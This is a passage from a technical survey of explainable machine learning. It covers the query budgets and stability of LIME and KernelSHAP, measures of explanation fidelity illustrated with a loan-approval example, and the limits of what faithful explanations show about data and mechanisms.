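Karakaya and Ercetin ran this case many times with random masks and compared three ways of analyzing the outputs. Exhaustive search fitted each of the 66 pairs and kept the best fit. Lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, stood in for LIME. Their stand-in for KernelSHAP fitted ordinary least squares on all 12 features, then picked the two largest coefficients.

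Exhaustive search went abruptly from failure to success as the number of queries grew. Lasso needed more queries. Least squares needed the most, as expected, because a regression with 12 unknown scores has no unique solution with fewer than 12 outputs. The gap between exhaustive search and Lasso shows that there can be enough outputs to identify the right features before a standard method finds them. Exhaustive search isn't a practical replacement, though, because choosing 10 features out of 100 would mean fitting about 17 trillion sets.

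The simulation is weaker evidence for the theory's threshold. Karakaya and Ercetin found that exhaustive search began to succeed roughly when their estimate of the information in the outputs exceeded 6.04 bits. But the estimate also counts information about the size of the scores, so the match needn't hold in other cases. Their plot also marks k log(d/k) as the theoretical minimum, without dividing by C. In base 2 this is 5.2 queries, while their formula gives 1.35.

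### Regions and pixels

The theory also gives a reason to explain images by region. Dividing an image more finely creates more possible sets of relevant regions, which makes the message longer for the same number of queries. In a demonstration with 800 queries on a photograph of an astronaut, an explanation with about 60 regions highlighted the face, but one with about 10,000 separate pixels didn't.

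The model in this test was a function that Karakaya and Ercetin constructed, not a trained network. It summed the brightness inside a rectangle around the face and then added noise. The correct explanation is therefore known, but the function is much simpler than an image classifier.

With 300 queries, the recovered explanation correlated well with the correct one as long as there were far fewer than 150 regions. The correlation dropped rapidly as the number of regions approached 300 and eventually fell towards zero. Karakaya and Ercetin see this as an information limit that no method could avoid. But they recovered the scores with a form of least squares, which becomes unreliable when it has as many unknowns as outputs, so the drop near 300 may only reflect their choice of method.

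The claim of impossibility also depends on the explainer's prior information. A 100-by-100 grid contains about 25 million rectangles, so an explainer restricted to rectangles would need only 24.6 bits to identify the right one. If the noise were low enough, it could find all four edges in about 28 queries by repeatedly halving the search area for each. The advice to use larger regions when queries are scarce is still reasonable for explainers without such prior information.

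### Interactions and error floors

Another set of simulations, by Karakaya and Ercetin, used fewer queries than features and made the output harder to interpret by adding either random noise or interactions between features. With random noise added to a weighted sum, the error rate fell sharply from nearly 1 to nearly 0 once the signal was strong enough, and this drop occurred at a higher noise level for Lasso than for the dense regression. With interactions and no random noise, both methods reached an error floor, sometimes naming the wrong set of features even when the interactions were fairly weak.

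Karakaya and Ercetin attribute the floor to a shortage of information, but their results show only that two methods failed, both of which assume a weighted sum. If an interaction requires two features to be on together, switching on one feature at a time reveals every score exactly, however strong the interactions are. That takes one query per feature, more than their budget allowed. The floor therefore depends on the choice of masks and the query budget as well as the model.

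Another remedy, used by many explainers, is to pair each mask with its opposite, which switches on exactly the features that the mask switches off. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) prove why this helps in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Any function of the masks is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a mask and its opposite, and an odd part, which changes sign. Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and pairing separates it from the even part.

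A model's odd part is half the difference between its outputs for a mask and its opposite. For a model that outputs 1 only if two features are both on, the odd part is ½ when both are on, −½ when both are off, and 0 when only one is on. This equals ½z₁ + ½z₂ − ½, so the interaction has become a weighted sum, and a regression can recover the correct Shapley value of ½ for each feature. Fumagalli and colleagues cite an earlier proof that KernelSHAP with paired masks recovers Shapley values exactly when no interaction involves more than two features. Pairwise interactions therefore need not cause an error floor when estimating Shapley values, which divide each interaction among its features. Karakaya and Ercetin's target, by contrast, leaves interactions out.

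### How much LIME and KernelSHAP vary between runs

Repeated explanations of the same output from a trained model often differ. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case, with 1,000 altered copies each time, and only three of the top five features appeared consistently. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one case with a budget of 200. The selected features had an average overlap of 0.74, where 1 would mean the same set every time. According to the paper, the random choice of masks is probably the main cause. *BayLIME* (2020) reports that running the black-box model takes up most of LIME's time, and that querying it less makes the explanations less consistent.

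Explanations are more stable with larger query budgets. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people using 12 features. Feature rankings from two runs of the same method had a typical correlation of 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME, and the top three features were usually the same. KernelSHAP used 1,500 masks with 40 background rows each, or up to 60,000 queries to the forest per explanation, while LIME used 5,000, so the comparison doesn't show which method would be more stable with the same number of queries.

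Patel's figures are evidence against Karakaya and Ercetin's recommendation to treat instability as a sign that an explainer is operating beyond capacity. LIME's linear fit typically accounted for about 55% of the variance in the forest's outputs. If the remaining variance is treated as noise, one query can carry up to about 0.57 bits, and 5,000 queries up to about 2,800. Ranking all 12 features takes only 29 bits, so the converse gives no reason to expect instability here. More likely, features with nearly equal scores swap places because of small sampling errors.

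Such swaps barely change some common measures of stability. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) measures stability by the average cosine similarity between repeated explanations, which is 1 when all the scores keep the same proportions. If two features score 0.30 and 0.29 in one run and 0.29 and 0.30 in the next, the leading feature changes but the similarity is still 0.999.

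The leading feature can change between runs even when the explainer tries every mask. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran KernelSHAP five times on each case with the trained model fixed. For a neural network on a credit data set with ten features, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between runs. Ten features have only 1,024 masks, which was also the explainer's limit, so raising the limit would not have helped. The variation probably came from the random choice of 100 background customers, whose values replaced those of the masked features.

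The query-channel theory doesn't cover this problem because it assumes a fixed message, whereas the correct Shapley values change with the background. Choosing a more representative background reduced the disagreement to 32.0%. Summarising the customers as a few clusters made the runs agree much more closely, but the resulting scores were three to eight times further from the full-data scores than those from random sampling. Runs disagreed much less on two other data sets, where the typical leading feature kept first place about 96–97% of the time.

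### Getting more from each query

Proven upper limits on the number of queries needed are often far above the number people use. *Adalina* (2026) proves that a version of KernelSHAP needs at most a number of queries proportional to n log n/ε² for n features and a total error of ε, and presents a method without the log n factor. For 12 features, outputs between −1 and 1, and a 95% chance of an error below 0.1, the KernelSHAP formula gives nearly 90,000 queries. Since 12 features have only 4,096 masks, running them all would take fewer queries and give an exact result.

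Choosing better masks is one way to save queries. *Green LIME* (2025) applies the statistical theory of experimental design to LIME. LeverageSHAP, a variant of KernelSHAP, favours the masks that most influence the regression. As *PolySHAP* (2026) explains, this amounts to giving every mask size an equal chance, and its guarantee requires a number of masks that grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

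Another way is to fit a richer model to the outputs. RegressionMSR, from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), fits a model and then uses its predictions to adjust the estimates. Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP uses a set of decision trees to find the most important odd interactions, then fits a regression to those alone. They compared the methods' mean squared errors at roughly 100 masks per feature:

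| Method | Text, 14 features | Cancer data, 30 features | Crime data, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeverageSHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000032 | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000031 | 0.00030 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.0000042 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over eight data sets but didn't rank first on all of them. Fumagalli and colleagues claim an advantage only for larger budgets. These errors measure distance from the exact Shapley values, so a small error doesn't show that Shapley values are the right explanation.

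*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) looks for interactions between words. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores and miss that the two words work together. SPEX builds its masks from an error-correcting code, so that it can decode which combination of words caused the changes in output, as if decoding a message from a noisy channel. With the settings in the paper, an input of 1,000 words takes about 38,000 queries, whereas there are over 8 trillion ways to choose five words from it. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) reports needing a tenth as many queries as SPEX, by assuming that when a large group of words interacts, smaller groups within it usually do too.

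Such savings depend on the model having the assumed structure and can be modest. For images with 49 regions, *Less is More* (2025) needs up to 1,660 queries, compared with 2,500 for a standard step-by-step ranking, and it notes that methods with a fixed query budget can use fewer.

Each case needs fewer queries when the goal is an average over many cases rather than an explanation of a single output. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives affect five language models, with only 200 masks for each of 285 questions in the main experiment. That is two outputs per unknown score, the ratio at which the image explanations began to fail. But the 285 questions gave 57,000 outputs per model, enough to detect the adjectives with large effects. The whole study took about 1.4 million calls to the models.

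## Measures of fidelity and how they have been tested

Researchers have proposed more than 400 measures of explanation quality, which a review by Dembinsky and colleagues sorts into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups directly measure fidelity, or how well an explanation matches the model. The review orders these 18 by how much the test interferes with the model. Some tests only compare outputs, others change the inputs or the model itself, and the most demanding require a case whose right explanation is known in advance.

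| What the tester does | Examples | Publications proposing a version |
|---|---|---|
| Compares a surrogate's outputs with the model's | Agreement, R² | 34 |
| Changes inputs without using the explanation's ranking | Infidelity | 10 |
| Removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest or lowest | Deletion, insertion, sufficiency, comprehensiveness | 75 |
| Scrambles the model's learned numbers | Parameter randomisation | 5 |
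| Retrains a model without the top-ranked inputs, or with only those | Remove and retrain | 10 |
| Compares the explanation with a known or annotated answer | Artificial data, human annotations | 119 |

The counts cover original proposals, so they don't show how often people use each test. Few of the measures have an agreed threshold for a good score.

### Agreement between a surrogate and its model

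Agreement is the share of inputs on which a surrogate g gives the same answer as its model f. A surrogate can have high agreement even if it never gives the rarer answer. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 1,000 loan applications. A surrogate that approves every application agrees with the model in 95% of cases but reproduces none of the refusals. A second surrogate reproduces 40 of the 50 refusals but also refuses 70 applications that the model approves. It differs from the model on 80 applications, so its agreement is only 92%.

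Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement one would expect if the surrogate handed out the same number of refusals at random. For the surrogate that approves everyone, both are 0.95, so κ is 0. The second surrogate refuses 11% of applicants and the model refuses 5%, which gives p_e = 0.11 × 0.05 + 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.851 and κ = 0.069/0.149 ≈ 0.46.

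For models that output a number, the usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σ [f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)]² / Σ [f(xᵢ) − f̄]²,

where f̄ is the model's average output. A perfect surrogate scores 1 and a surrogate that always gives the average scores 0. Worse surrogates score below zero, with no lower limit. R² doesn't solve the problem of rare answers. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, every disagreement adds 1 to the top of the fraction, so R² ranks surrogates exactly as agreement does.

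| | Approves everyone | Finds 40 of the 50 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 95% | 92% |
| R² | −0.05 | −0.68 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.46 |
| Mutual information with the model's answers (0.29 bits at most) | 0 bits | 0.10 bits |

Kappa also depends on the sample. The second surrogate matches the model on 80% of refusals and 93% of approvals. If half the sample were refusals and these two rates stayed the same, its agreement would fall to 86% and its kappa would rise to 0.73. It is therefore safer to report the rate for each answer separately, as Moradi and Samwald did in a 2021 paper that the review cites.

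R² has a similar weakness, because it compares the surrogate's errors with the spread of the model's outputs. Suppose a surrogate of a credit-scoring model is typically off by 5 points. In a sample where the model's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, R² is 1 − 5²/20² = 0.94. Among applicants with similar scores, where the standard deviation is 5, R² is 0 even though the errors are no larger.

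A local surrogate has to match the model only near one case. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos fit theirs by minimising a weighted error,

Σ π(xᵢ, x) · [f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)]²,

where x is the case and π is LIME's closeness weight, exp(−D²/σ²). To score the result, they use R² on altered copies of the case, without the weights, and average it over all the cases. A surrogate may therefore fit the nearest copies well and still get a poor score. The average is also fragile. If 99 explanations score 0.9 and one scores −50, the average is 0.39.

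### Removing features and running the model again

Attributions and short lists of reasons make no predictions of their own, so testers usually check them by removing features from the input. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two widely used measures for lists. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define them in terms of s, the model's score for the output that the explanation concerns:

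Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the listed features), where lower is better

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the listed features), where higher is better

A list of features scores well on sufficiency if those features alone are enough to produce the model's output, and on comprehensiveness if removing them changes the output substantially. Listing every feature usually gives a very good score on both, so a fair comparison needs lists of equal length.

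Even then the two can disagree. The loan model of the earlier sections approves anyone with a high income and a clean record, and anyone with savings and a guarantor. Omar has all four. If "no" replaces each missing answer, two lists of his reasons score as follows:

| Reasons listed for Omar's approval | Sufficiency (0 is best) | Comprehensiveness (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| High income, clean record | 0 | 0 |
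| High income, savings | 1 | 1 |

The first list is enough for approval, but removing it doesn't change the decision because Omar still has savings and a guarantor. Removing the second list blocks both routes to approval, but income and savings alone wouldn't be enough for a loan. Each list is the best possible on one measure and the worst on the other. Shanklin and colleagues show that such reversals can occur between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity.

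Deletion curves apply the same idea to a full ranking of features. The tester removes the features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the score after each step. A common summary is the area over the curve,

(1/(K + 1)) Σ [s(x) − s(x without the top k features)], summed over k = 0, …, K,

which is large if the score drops early. Insertion curves start from a blank input and add the features back in order, so a good ranking makes the score rise early. For Omar, the order "income, record, savings, guarantor" loses the approval at the third deletion and regains it at the second insertion. Swapping record and savings loses it at the second deletion and regains it at the third insertion. Deletion therefore favours one order and insertion the other. His exact Shapley values are no help, because all four are 0.14 and the result depends on how the program breaks the tie.

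Infidelity tests the size of the scores as well as their order:

Infidelity = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²],

where φ is the list of scores, I is a random change to the input, and φ·I is the change in output that the scores predict. Lower is better. The result depends heavily on which changes the tester draws. If the test removes one of Omar's four relevant features at a time, the model still approves him every time. A list that gives every feature a score of zero is then perfect, while his exact Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.02. If the test removes two of the four at a time, the zeros score 0.67 and the Shapley values score 0.37, so the ranking reverses. A test that always removed everything at once would check only that the scores add up to the right total, and would pass a list that gave all the credit to irrelevant features.

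Some measures use a correlation instead. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) applies five measures, including the Faithfulness Estimate, which ranges from −1 to 1 depending on how well the scores track the changes in output. Doubling every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so this measure can't detect scores that are all too large by the same factor.

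### Inputs unlike any the model was trained on

Removing a feature means putting something in its place, and the result may be an input unlike the model's training data, such as a photograph with a grey patch. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, demonstrate the problem for models that classify networks of linked points. Their model was trained on graphs in which a link was either present or absent, but explainers commonly search for the important links by giving links fractional weights. The model classified one graph correctly, but misclassified it when the links in the decisive part had a weight of 0.9 and the rest had 0.3, even though the decisive part was still there. If a deletion test uses inputs like these, a drop in the score may show only that the model handles unfamiliar inputs badly.

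The best-known fix is remove and retrain, which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. The tester deletes the top-ranked features from all the training data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much performance falls. Because the new model was trained on data with the same gaps, the test inputs resemble its training data. But it is a different model and may rely on different features. Suppose that the people with savings in a bank's records are exactly the people who own homes. A model trained without the savings column can use home ownership instead and lose no accuracy. The test would then score savings as unimportant, even if the original model used savings and not home ownership. Dembinsky and colleagues add that the test measures how informative an explainer's chosen features are on average, and doesn't check any single explanation.

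A second repair is to train the original model on incomplete inputs from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that the scores predict the effects of a given family of changes to within a set tolerance, and that training has prepared the model for those changes. This is sound, but it doesn't help a bank that has to explain a refusal by a model already in use.

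Chen and colleagues leave the original model unchanged, train a second model on both ordinary and re-weighted graphs, and explain the second model. They prove that the two models almost surely have the same explanation if both are close to the lowest possible error and each case has a single right explanation. Omar's approval has two right explanations, so this kind of result wouldn't apply to it.

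The tester can also fill the gap with realistic values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two ways of doing this. The marginal method takes the missing value from a reference set regardless of the applicant's other answers, while the conditional method takes it only from applicants who share those answers. The two give the same result when features are independent, and otherwise they generally differ. In the bank's records, where every homeowner has savings, the marginal method would invent homeowners without them. The conditional method would fill in "yes" for every homeowner's missing answer, so it could never show that savings matter. Neither method is safe when features are strongly related, though the conditional method at least keeps the test to applicants who could exist.

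### Neighbourhoods and baselines that reverse a ranking

Maria, whom the loan model refuses, has a clean record and savings but a low income and no guarantor. Consider two surrogates for her case. One approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor, and the other approves anyone with a high income and a clean record. If the squared distance between two applicants is the number of answers on which they differ, the formula for π gives these weighted rates of agreement with the model:

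| Width of the neighbourhood | High income or guarantor | High income and clean record |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 89% | 84% |
| σ = 2 | 75% | 81% |

Which surrogate is better depends on whether σ is above or below about 1.28. Nothing in the model determines σ, and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list it among the sensitive settings users have to tune.

The baseline, meaning whatever replaces a missing feature, can reverse a ranking just as easily. Suppose one explanation of Maria's refusal lists only her low income and another lists only the missing guarantor. The tester removes a feature by replacing Maria's value with that of a randomly chosen applicant. Because Maria has a clean record, the model approves her whenever the replacement gives her a high income or a guarantor. The comprehensiveness of "low income" is therefore the share of applicants with high incomes, and that of "no guarantor" is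 the share with guarantors. If half the applicants have high incomes and a tenth have guarantors, "low income" ranks higher, with 0.5 against 0.1. At a branch where a fifth have high incomes and two fifths have guarantors, it ranks lower, with 0.2 against 0.4.

A fixed baseline avoids this dependence on the other applicants, but it can make the test useless. If "no" replaces every missing answer, the loan model refuses the blank application, and any explanation of any refusal gets a perfect sufficiency score. The life-expectancy experiment described earlier showed that the choice of baseline also matters for real networks.

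One repair is a measure without such settings. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, object that pixel-removal scores depend on the baseline and the order of removal. They start from the fact that many explainers for images smooth the model's gradients, which amounts to explaining a smoother surrogate. To measure how much fine detail an explanation contains, they use its expected frequency,

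EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω,

where S(ω) is the strength of the pattern at spatial frequency ω. The "explanation gap" is the difference in expected frequency between the explanations of the original model and of the surrogate. It needs no baseline, but it tests very little. A heatmap and its mirror image contain the same frequencies, so an explanation that highlighted the wrong side of every photograph could have a gap of zero.

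A narrower fix is to adjust for how much of the input each explanation removes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that tests may unfairly penalise explainers whose scores cause more information to be lost, and it normalises for the expected loss.

Shanklin and colleagues suggest choosing the comparison to suit the explanation's purpose. They ask what justifies each choice in a measure: which comparisons to make, how to judge each one, and how to combine the results. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must state the principal reasons. One American bank has proposed using a type of Shapley value to rank possible notices of a fixed length by the average contribution of the reasons in them. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal setting supports some of the choices in this procedure and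 leaves others open.

This seems the most promising approach, because no baseline is right for every purpose. A notice explaining why Maria failed should compare her with people who succeeded, rather than with an imaginary applicant who answered "no" to everything. If several baselines are defensible, the tester should try them all and report whether the ranking stays the same.

### Explanations that encode the answer

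Some tests train a new predictor to recover the model's answers from the highlighted features alone. An explainer can pass such a test by encoding the model's answer in its choice of features. Suppose the "online application" and "account at the bank" fields have no effect on the loan model, but the explainer highlights the first for every approval and the second for every refusal. The new predictor will always be right, because it learns which field goes with which answer. Measuring the usable information in an explanation's highlighted words, as described earlier, has the same weakness.

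One can detect this by comparing two probabilities. The first is the chance of approval given the highlighted values, for someone who decided which fields to look at before knowing the answer. The second is the chance of approval given the same values and the fact that the explainer chose them. For "online application: yes", the first is 44%, the average for the whole table, and the second is 100%. The entire difference comes from the explainer's choice of field, which encodes the answer. Short but honest explanations can also encode the answer to some extent. The model approves 25% of low-income applicants, but if an explainer gives "low income" as a reason only when the answer is "refuse", a reader who knows this can be certain of the refusal.

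Training the predictor on inputs with randomly chosen fields hidden fixes this problem. The pattern of visible fields then has no connection with the answer, so the predictor can learn only from their values. Given only "online application: yes", it predicts a 44% chance of approval, whichever answer the explainer chose that field to signal. The uncertainty stays at 0.99 bits, so the explainer gets no credit for cheating. Dembinsky and colleagues report that Jethani and colleagues (2021) used this kind of random masking to make models more stable on incomplete inputs.

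The test still gives some credit to explanations that cite irrelevant features. For example, a model approves an applicant because she has savings and a guarantor. She also has a high income but has missed payments, and her income made no difference to the decision. An explanation that mentions only her high income still raises the predicted chance of approval from 44% to 63%. The correct explanation raises it to 100%, so the test ranks the two correctly, but a middling score can't confirm that a feature played any part in the decision.

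### Testing the measures

The first well-known checks of this kind tested explainers for images. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and generated the explanations again. A heatmap that hardly changes can't depend much on what the network learned. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Some popular explainers produced convincing-looking heatmaps that depended on neither the model nor the labels. The checks can expose a bad explainer, but passing them doesn't show that an explainer is good, because one that drew a random pattern from the network's numbers would also pass easily.

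Some benchmarks compare explanations with known answers. Dembinsky and colleagues count 119 publications that use them, 69 with human annotations and 50 with artificial data. Human annotations show what people consider relevant, so a faithful explanation will score badly if the model relies on something else. On some data sets, an explanation that always highlights the centre of the picture scores well. Artificial data are better suited to testing fidelity. Researchers typically hide a trigger in the input that determines the label, tile several images into a mosaic so that the relevant tile is known, or calculate the labels from a noise-free formula.

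Some benchmarks judge explanations against the rule that produced the data, but the model may have learned a different rule. If savings and home ownership always occur together, a network can predict perfectly from either. If the benchmark's rule uses savings but the network uses home ownership, the benchmark would mark a correct explanation as wrong. Twelve publications avoid this problem by testing explainers on models whose workings are known.

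The loan model is one of these, and it is small enough to test the measures exactly. Chan and colleagues, whose work Shanklin and colleagues cite, judged measures by how often they rank a faithful explanation above a random one. For each of the 448 approved rows of the loan table, let the faithful explanation be a pair of facts that is enough for approval. Compare it with a random pair of the ten facts, with "no" for missing answers and a tie counting as half a win:

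| Applicants | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, one route (384 rows) | 99% | 81% |
| Approved, both routes (64 rows) | 98% | 46% |
| Refused (576 rows) | 50% | 50% |

For applicants like Omar, comprehensiveness does slightly worse than a coin toss. For refusals, both measures always produce ties, because the blank application is also refused. Changing the baseline from "no" to "yes" would make refusals testable but turn every approval into a tie. The test also favored sufficiency, because it defined the faithful explanation as a sufficient one. Any ranking of measures by this method depends on what the tester counts as faithful, and the measures are based on different definitions of that.

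Published studies also find that measures of fidelity disagree. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychometrics (psychological measurement) and found that measures for image explanations don't all capture the same notion of fidelity. Azzolin and colleagues found enough disagreement among measures for graph networks to question whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal for them. That conclusion goes too far if the measures assess different properties, as with Omar's two lists of reasons, which scored in opposite ways even though both scores were correct.

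A recent experiment shows how much the choice of measure can matter. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the SHAP scores of 116 features inside a language model with the effects of steering those features (artificially changing their strength). With a linear classifier, SHAP passed the test of importance (correlation 0.256) but failed the test of direction (−0.054, statistically indistinguishable from zero). The classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.410 on direction. Results were similar with a small neural network, where SHAP's correlation was 0.279 for importance and not significant for direction.

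This fits the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that SHAP can be no better than guessing at predicting whether the output will rise or fall. With a linear classifier, a SHAP score can also have the opposite sign to the feature's weight, as explained earlier. A correlation of 0.256 is modest and corresponds to less than 7% of the variance.

Some evaluations compare explainers with each other rather than with the model. Nineteen publications propose this, often with SHAP as the reference. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues studied six explainers on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Explainers can agree because they share a bias, or disagree because they approximate different parts of the model, so their level of agreement is not good evidence about fidelity.

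There are still no large comparisons of the measures themselves. Dembinsky and colleagues ran no experiments, and they leave the question of when measures agree or contradict each other to future work. For now, the most reliable evidence comes from models whose workings are known, and it is uncertain how well that evidence applies to large networks.

### What a fidelity report should state

"The explanation is 92% faithful" means very little by itself. Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution is meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind it, and propose a checklist for reporting them. The same applies to a fidelity score, and a usable report would include at least the following:

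- The exact version of the model that the tester ran, with its date and any threshold that turns scores into decisions. After retraining, the old score describes a model that is no longer in use.
- The inputs, including where they came from, how common each answer was, and the width of the neighbourhood if the explanation is local.
- The measure and its formula, whether high or low is better, and the score of a trivial explanation on the same test. In the refusal example, a reader who learns that approving everyone scores 95% will not be impressed by 92%.
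- The baseline, the way of removing features, and the reason for choosing them, with results for any other baseline that would have been equally reasonable.
- The uncertainty. If the 1,000 applications are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement of 92% runs from about 90% to 94%. For the 40 refusals found out of 50, it runs from 67% to 89%. If the explainer draws random samples, the report should also give the variation between runs.

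## What high fidelity does and does not guarantee: experiments

Readers of an explanation usually want more than an accurate account of how the model behaves on the test inputs. A bank wants to know what makes borrowers repay, an auditor wants to know whether the model has a hidden fault, and a loan officer wants to make better decisions. A high score on a sensible measure of fidelity guarantees none of this, although explanations have sometimes helped.

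### Faithful surrogates and actual outcomes

The linear surrogate described earlier, which matched a network's predictions of medical insurance costs far better than it matched the actual costs, comes from a set of three experiments. In each, Eshbaugh measured how close a network was to linear using the linearity score, the R² between the network's outputs and those of the linear function that best fits them. The insurance network scored 0.92; a score of 1 would mean it behaved exactly like a linear model.

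High fidelity to an accurate network limits how inaccurate the surrogate can be. The surrogate's typical error on the costs can't exceed its typical distance from the network plus the network's own typical error. Here, if the network's predictions vary about as much as the costs do, the surrogate's R² on the costs must be at least 0.59. This is a weak guarantee, and the surrogate's actual R² of 0.67 was not far above it.

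Eshbaugh reports several cases where a faithful surrogate did worse than a linear model fitted to the data, but this is clear only in the insurance data. In a test on the curve x·sin(x), the network had an R² of 0.98, while the surrogate and the directly fitted line both scored about −0.01. The linearity score was also −0.01, correctly indicating that the surrogate was useless.

The third experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained a network on homes in the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it on similar homes and on the top and bottom tenths. The linearity score was about 0.65 for both similar homes and the top tenth, but the surrogate's typical error was 38% larger than the network's on similar homes and 9% smaller in the top tenth. The network had probably learned curves that no longer applied at high incomes, and the surrogate left them out. A score of 0.65 is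 hardly high fidelity, but the reversal shows that users can't rely on a steady score to choose which of the two models to trust on new data.

### Explanations read as facts about the data

Researchers in business and economics often explain a model to learn about customers or borrowers. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, searched more than 700 papers and found 150 that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model. In 42% of these, the researchers treated the explanation scores as facts about the data, for example by writing that a feature with a positive score has a positive effect on the outcome. Another 15% used ambiguous wording.

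To test this practice, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applicants with ten features and a known linear rule for approval. They trained a neural network that was right in 86% of test cases, used SHAP and LIME to explain its outputs for 100 applicants, and compared the resulting scores with the true effects. SHAP did no better than random numbers at giving the sign of an effect or ranking the features, while LIME did better. They then repeated the test on 100 simulated data sets with independent features and no noise, where the models were right 82–99% of the time. With more than 20 features, SHAP generally gave the right sign less than half the time, and LIME gave it about half the time.

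Much of SHAP's failure is a matter of misreading, because a SHAP score can have the opposite sign to the feature's effect, as explained earlier. For a linear model with independent features, the score of feature j is

βⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ),

where βⱼ is the feature's true effect, xⱼ is the applicant's value and x̄ⱼ is the average value. One simulated applicant, John, earned a positive score for having no missed payments, even though missed payments reduce the chance of approval. If a feature's values are spread evenly around the average, half the applicants are below it, so even perfect SHAP scores for a perfect model would have the "wrong" sign half the time.

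Ragodos and colleagues therefore divided each score by xⱼ − x̄ⱼ. This raised the average rank correlation with the true effects from near 0 to about 0.6, but it didn't remove all the errors. John was married, which slightly helped applicants under the true rule, yet his SHAP score for marriage was negative. Married applicants in the simulation were more likely to have a cosigner, and a network can shift weight between related features without losing accuracy. Both explainers improved when the features were independent, and also when the network was more accurate. Even with a network that ranked applicants almost perfectly, some signs were wrong.

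Averaging LIME's scores over ten different networks improved the signs and rankings, while averaging SHAP and LIME scores for a single network did not help. This makes sense because combining explanations of one model can't correct what that model learned wrongly, whereas other models may have made different mistakes.

Ragodos and colleagues also tried their remedies on real home-loan applications. The explanations from both explainers moved closer to the effects found in an earlier econometric study. Those effects came from a logistic regression, so the test measured agreement with another model. They conclude that researchers should use explanations to suggest hypotheses about data and then test them by other means.

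### Perfect predictions and unknown mechanisms

Better models and explainers would remove some of these errors, but Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a gap would remain even if both were perfect. Reliability tests compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes, and fidelity tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither checks whether the model reaches its predictions in the same way that the world produces the outcomes.

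DeGrave and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. The explanations highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the images and the markers that label a patient's left or right side. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, which confirmed that the networks used the markers. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers indicated the source. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanations were faithful to the networks, but recognising that the markers were irrelevant to the disease required knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from.

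The second case is a misleading feature that never fails in testing. Suppose sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones at every hospital that anyone can test. A model that uses posture and a model that detects the disease then make identical predictions, and collecting more of the same data can't separate them. Telling them apart would take a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, which someone would have to arrange deliberately. A faithful explanation could show that a model uses posture, but it couldn't show that posture is not part of the disease.

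In the third case, the model is right on every possible input but may compute its answers by a different mechanism from nature's. This case proves somewhat less than Oh and Jin claim, because they count counterfactual relations as part of a phenomenon's structure. Two programs that agree on all 1,024 rows of the loan table also agree that Maria would have got the loan with a guarantor. If a model correctly predicts what happens whenever an experimenter changes its inputs, a faithful counterfactual explanation of the model is also true of the world, and only the inner mechanism remains unknown. But ordinary test data rarely show whether a model is right about such changes, so this objection to Oh and Jin offers little help in practice.

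A scientist could build causal assumptions into the model, but Oh and Jin reply that the knowledge then comes from the scientist, not the explanation. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) similarly holds that connecting a model's behaviour to physical causes requires input from outside the model. Oh and Jin still allow that explanations can suggest hypotheses worth investigating, provided that theory or experiments back them up.

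### Faults that the tester did not suspect

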